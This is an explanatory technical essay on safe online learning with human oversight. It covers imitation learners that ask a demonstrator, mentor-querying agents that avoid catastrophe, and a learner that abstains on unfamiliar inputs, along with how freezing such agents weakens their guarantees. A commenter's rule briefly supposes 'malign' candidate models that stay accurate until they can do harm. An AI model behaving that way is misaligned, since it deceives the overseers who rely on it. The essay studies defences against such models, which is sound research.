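Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that tries to imitate a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. The agent has a possibly infinite list of models of the demonstrator, and it updates its belief in each model, called the model's weight, whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it.

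For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the probability that is left over:

$$q=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi\in\text{top models}}\pi(a).$$

Suppose one top model gives action A probability 0.7 and action B probability 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes A with probability 0.4, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. If the two models gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

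If the true model is among the top models, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Including the times when the imitator asks the demonstrator, each action is at most $1+q$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, so an action that the demonstrator would never take cannot occur.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the top models at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its weight at the start. They also prove that

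$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t q_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so questions become rarer over time, although they need never stop completely.

This bound is too large to be useful in practice. With two actions, a starting weight of 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing the true model, $\alpha$ is $10^{-5}$ and the limit is about $5\times10^{19}$. The imitator could ask the demonstrator at every step for that many steps without exceeding the limit. The theorem about dangerous events is similarly weak. It shows that as an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, it also becomes less likely under the imitator. But with these settings and 1,000 steps, the limit on the imitator's probability is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is below about $e^{-360{,}000{,}000}$.

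In a simulation, the imitator did much better than the theoretical limit. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who left if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. It had about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it asked the demonstrator for help an average of 487 times in about 12,000 recommendations, and no client left. If all the models started with equal weight, the theoretical limit on requests for help would have been about $10^{50}$.

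A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, described a case in which the agent cannot avoid asking many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely models and 1,000 risky decisions, and each wrong model differs from the true one on a different decision. Since any model could be true, the agent has to ask nearly every time. A real human is one of an enormous number of possible demonstrators, so the number of questions could be unacceptably large.

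Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, for deterministic models and yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that the malign models, which are accurate until they can do harm, have a total starting weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and that the true model has a weight of at least $\delta$. The agent asks only if the total weights of the models that say yes and those that say no differ by $\varepsilon$ or less. If the difference is larger, the malign models can't have changed which answer has more weight. At first each question removes about half of the remaining weight, and later it removes at least one model, so the number of questions is of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.0001$, that is about 100. The first commenter accepted the calculation but thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$ might be astronomically large.

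All of these results assume that the true model is on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They also acknowledge that they have no general method for estimating $w$ to choose $\alpha$.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead of a list of possible worlds. In its model, the payoff in each round is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, which is much stronger than requiring only that average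 regret per round approach zero.

They assume that advice carries over to similar inputs. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the payoff of action $y$ on input $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\|x-x'\|.$$

Advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be almost as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and with $L=1$ the other action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns nothing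 about at least 9,000 of the sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Its average loss is about 0.00001 per round, which any ordinary regret bound would allow.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The agent runs a version of Hedge over the policies in the class, asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, and updates only in those rounds. Before taking the action its selected policy proposes, it checks whether the mentor took that action when asked about an earlier input close to the current one. If not, it asks the mentor. This check limits the harm from each mistake, while Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes.

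With $n$ numbers per input and $T$ rounds, regret falls roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions the agent asks grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million rounds and one number per input, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With ten numbers, far fewer than a language model's input would need, regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks 720,000 questions.

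The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to agents whose actions determine their later states, with no resets and infinitely many possible states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so it counts all the reward lost by entering a trap. Average regret and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor both approach zero. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour must be safe for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. The proof uses this to show that an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

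Kosoy's method requires a finite number of states, but its agent can do better than its adviser. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent does nearly as well as its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may too.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies the case closest to a frozen model with a rule for deferring. A fixed policy does the task, and a small learner decides in each round whether to use it or abstain. Abstaining earns 0, while using the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be useful on the most familiar kind of input, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

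Standard bandit algorithms start by trying every option. Liaw and Plaut prove that if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a single such trial can have infinite expected regret. Their learner therefore abstains on any input beyond a certain distance from the familiar ones. It divides the inputs within that distance into small cells and uses the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there.

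For i.i.d. inputs described by $n$ numbers, regret is at most of order

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot P(\|x\|\ge\ln T),$$

where $\|x\|$ measures how unfamiliar an input is. The last term is the cost of abstaining on inputs that the policy might have handled well. With two numbers and a million rounds, the power of $T$ is about 32,000, but the logarithmic factor multiplies it by about 2,600, so the bound exceeds a million. If every input is very unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee low regret, because it can't find out safely whether the policy works.

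Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. They also assume that abstaining is safe, which is reasonable for a program that proposes a bank transfer but not for a self-driving car on a motorway.

### Freezing an agent that can ask for help

These theorems are about agents that keep learning, but some steps of their proofs would still hold if the developer froze everything except the ability to ask or abstain.

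| Method | What must remain available after release | What a frozen version keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's delegation | The adviser, and updates to the agent's beliefs | It avoids traps, if the true hypothesis is still on its list |
| Cohen and colleagues' imitator | The demonstrator, less and less often but with no end date, and updates to the agent's beliefs | It never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, if the true model is among its top models |
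| Plaut and colleagues' agent | The mentor, a way to measure how similar inputs are, and updates from the mentor's answers | A limit on the harm from each mistake |
| Liaw and Plaut's abstaining learner | A safe way to abstain, and the result of every use of the policy | A limit on the expected loss each time it uses the policy |

In each case, freezing removes the limit on total regret. Kosoy's agent might keep following a safe but poor policy. Suppose a frozen version of Plaut and colleagues' agent makes a mistake on 1% of a million familiar inputs, and each mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Those 10,000 mistakes would cause one catastrophe on average, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only about 37%. Limiting the risk from each mistake is useful only if the number of mistakes is also limited, and it was Hedge's updates that limited the number.

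Freezing also weakens the imitator's protection. If its top models always disagree as much as in the earlier example, it asks with probability 0.3 at every step, and some actions remain 1.3 times as likely as with the demonstrator. A harmful sequence of 20 such actions could then be about 190 times as likely. With updates, $q$ would shrink and the imitator's probabilities would move closer to the demonstrator's.

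Freezing also means that the number of decisions referred to people never falls. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and a new kind of input makes up 5% of them. If the frozen version recognises these inputs as unfamiliar, it sends 50,000 decisions to people every day, while a version that learns from their answers sends fewer over time. A developer who wants to keep the tested weights can therefore preserve some safety by having people supervise the system permanently.

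The people who answer the system's questions must also answer quickly enough. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* asked whether waiting for an answer is safe, since many cautious systems might stop at the same time. Copies of one frozen model would be especially prone to this, because an input unfamiliar to one copy is unfamiliar to all of them.
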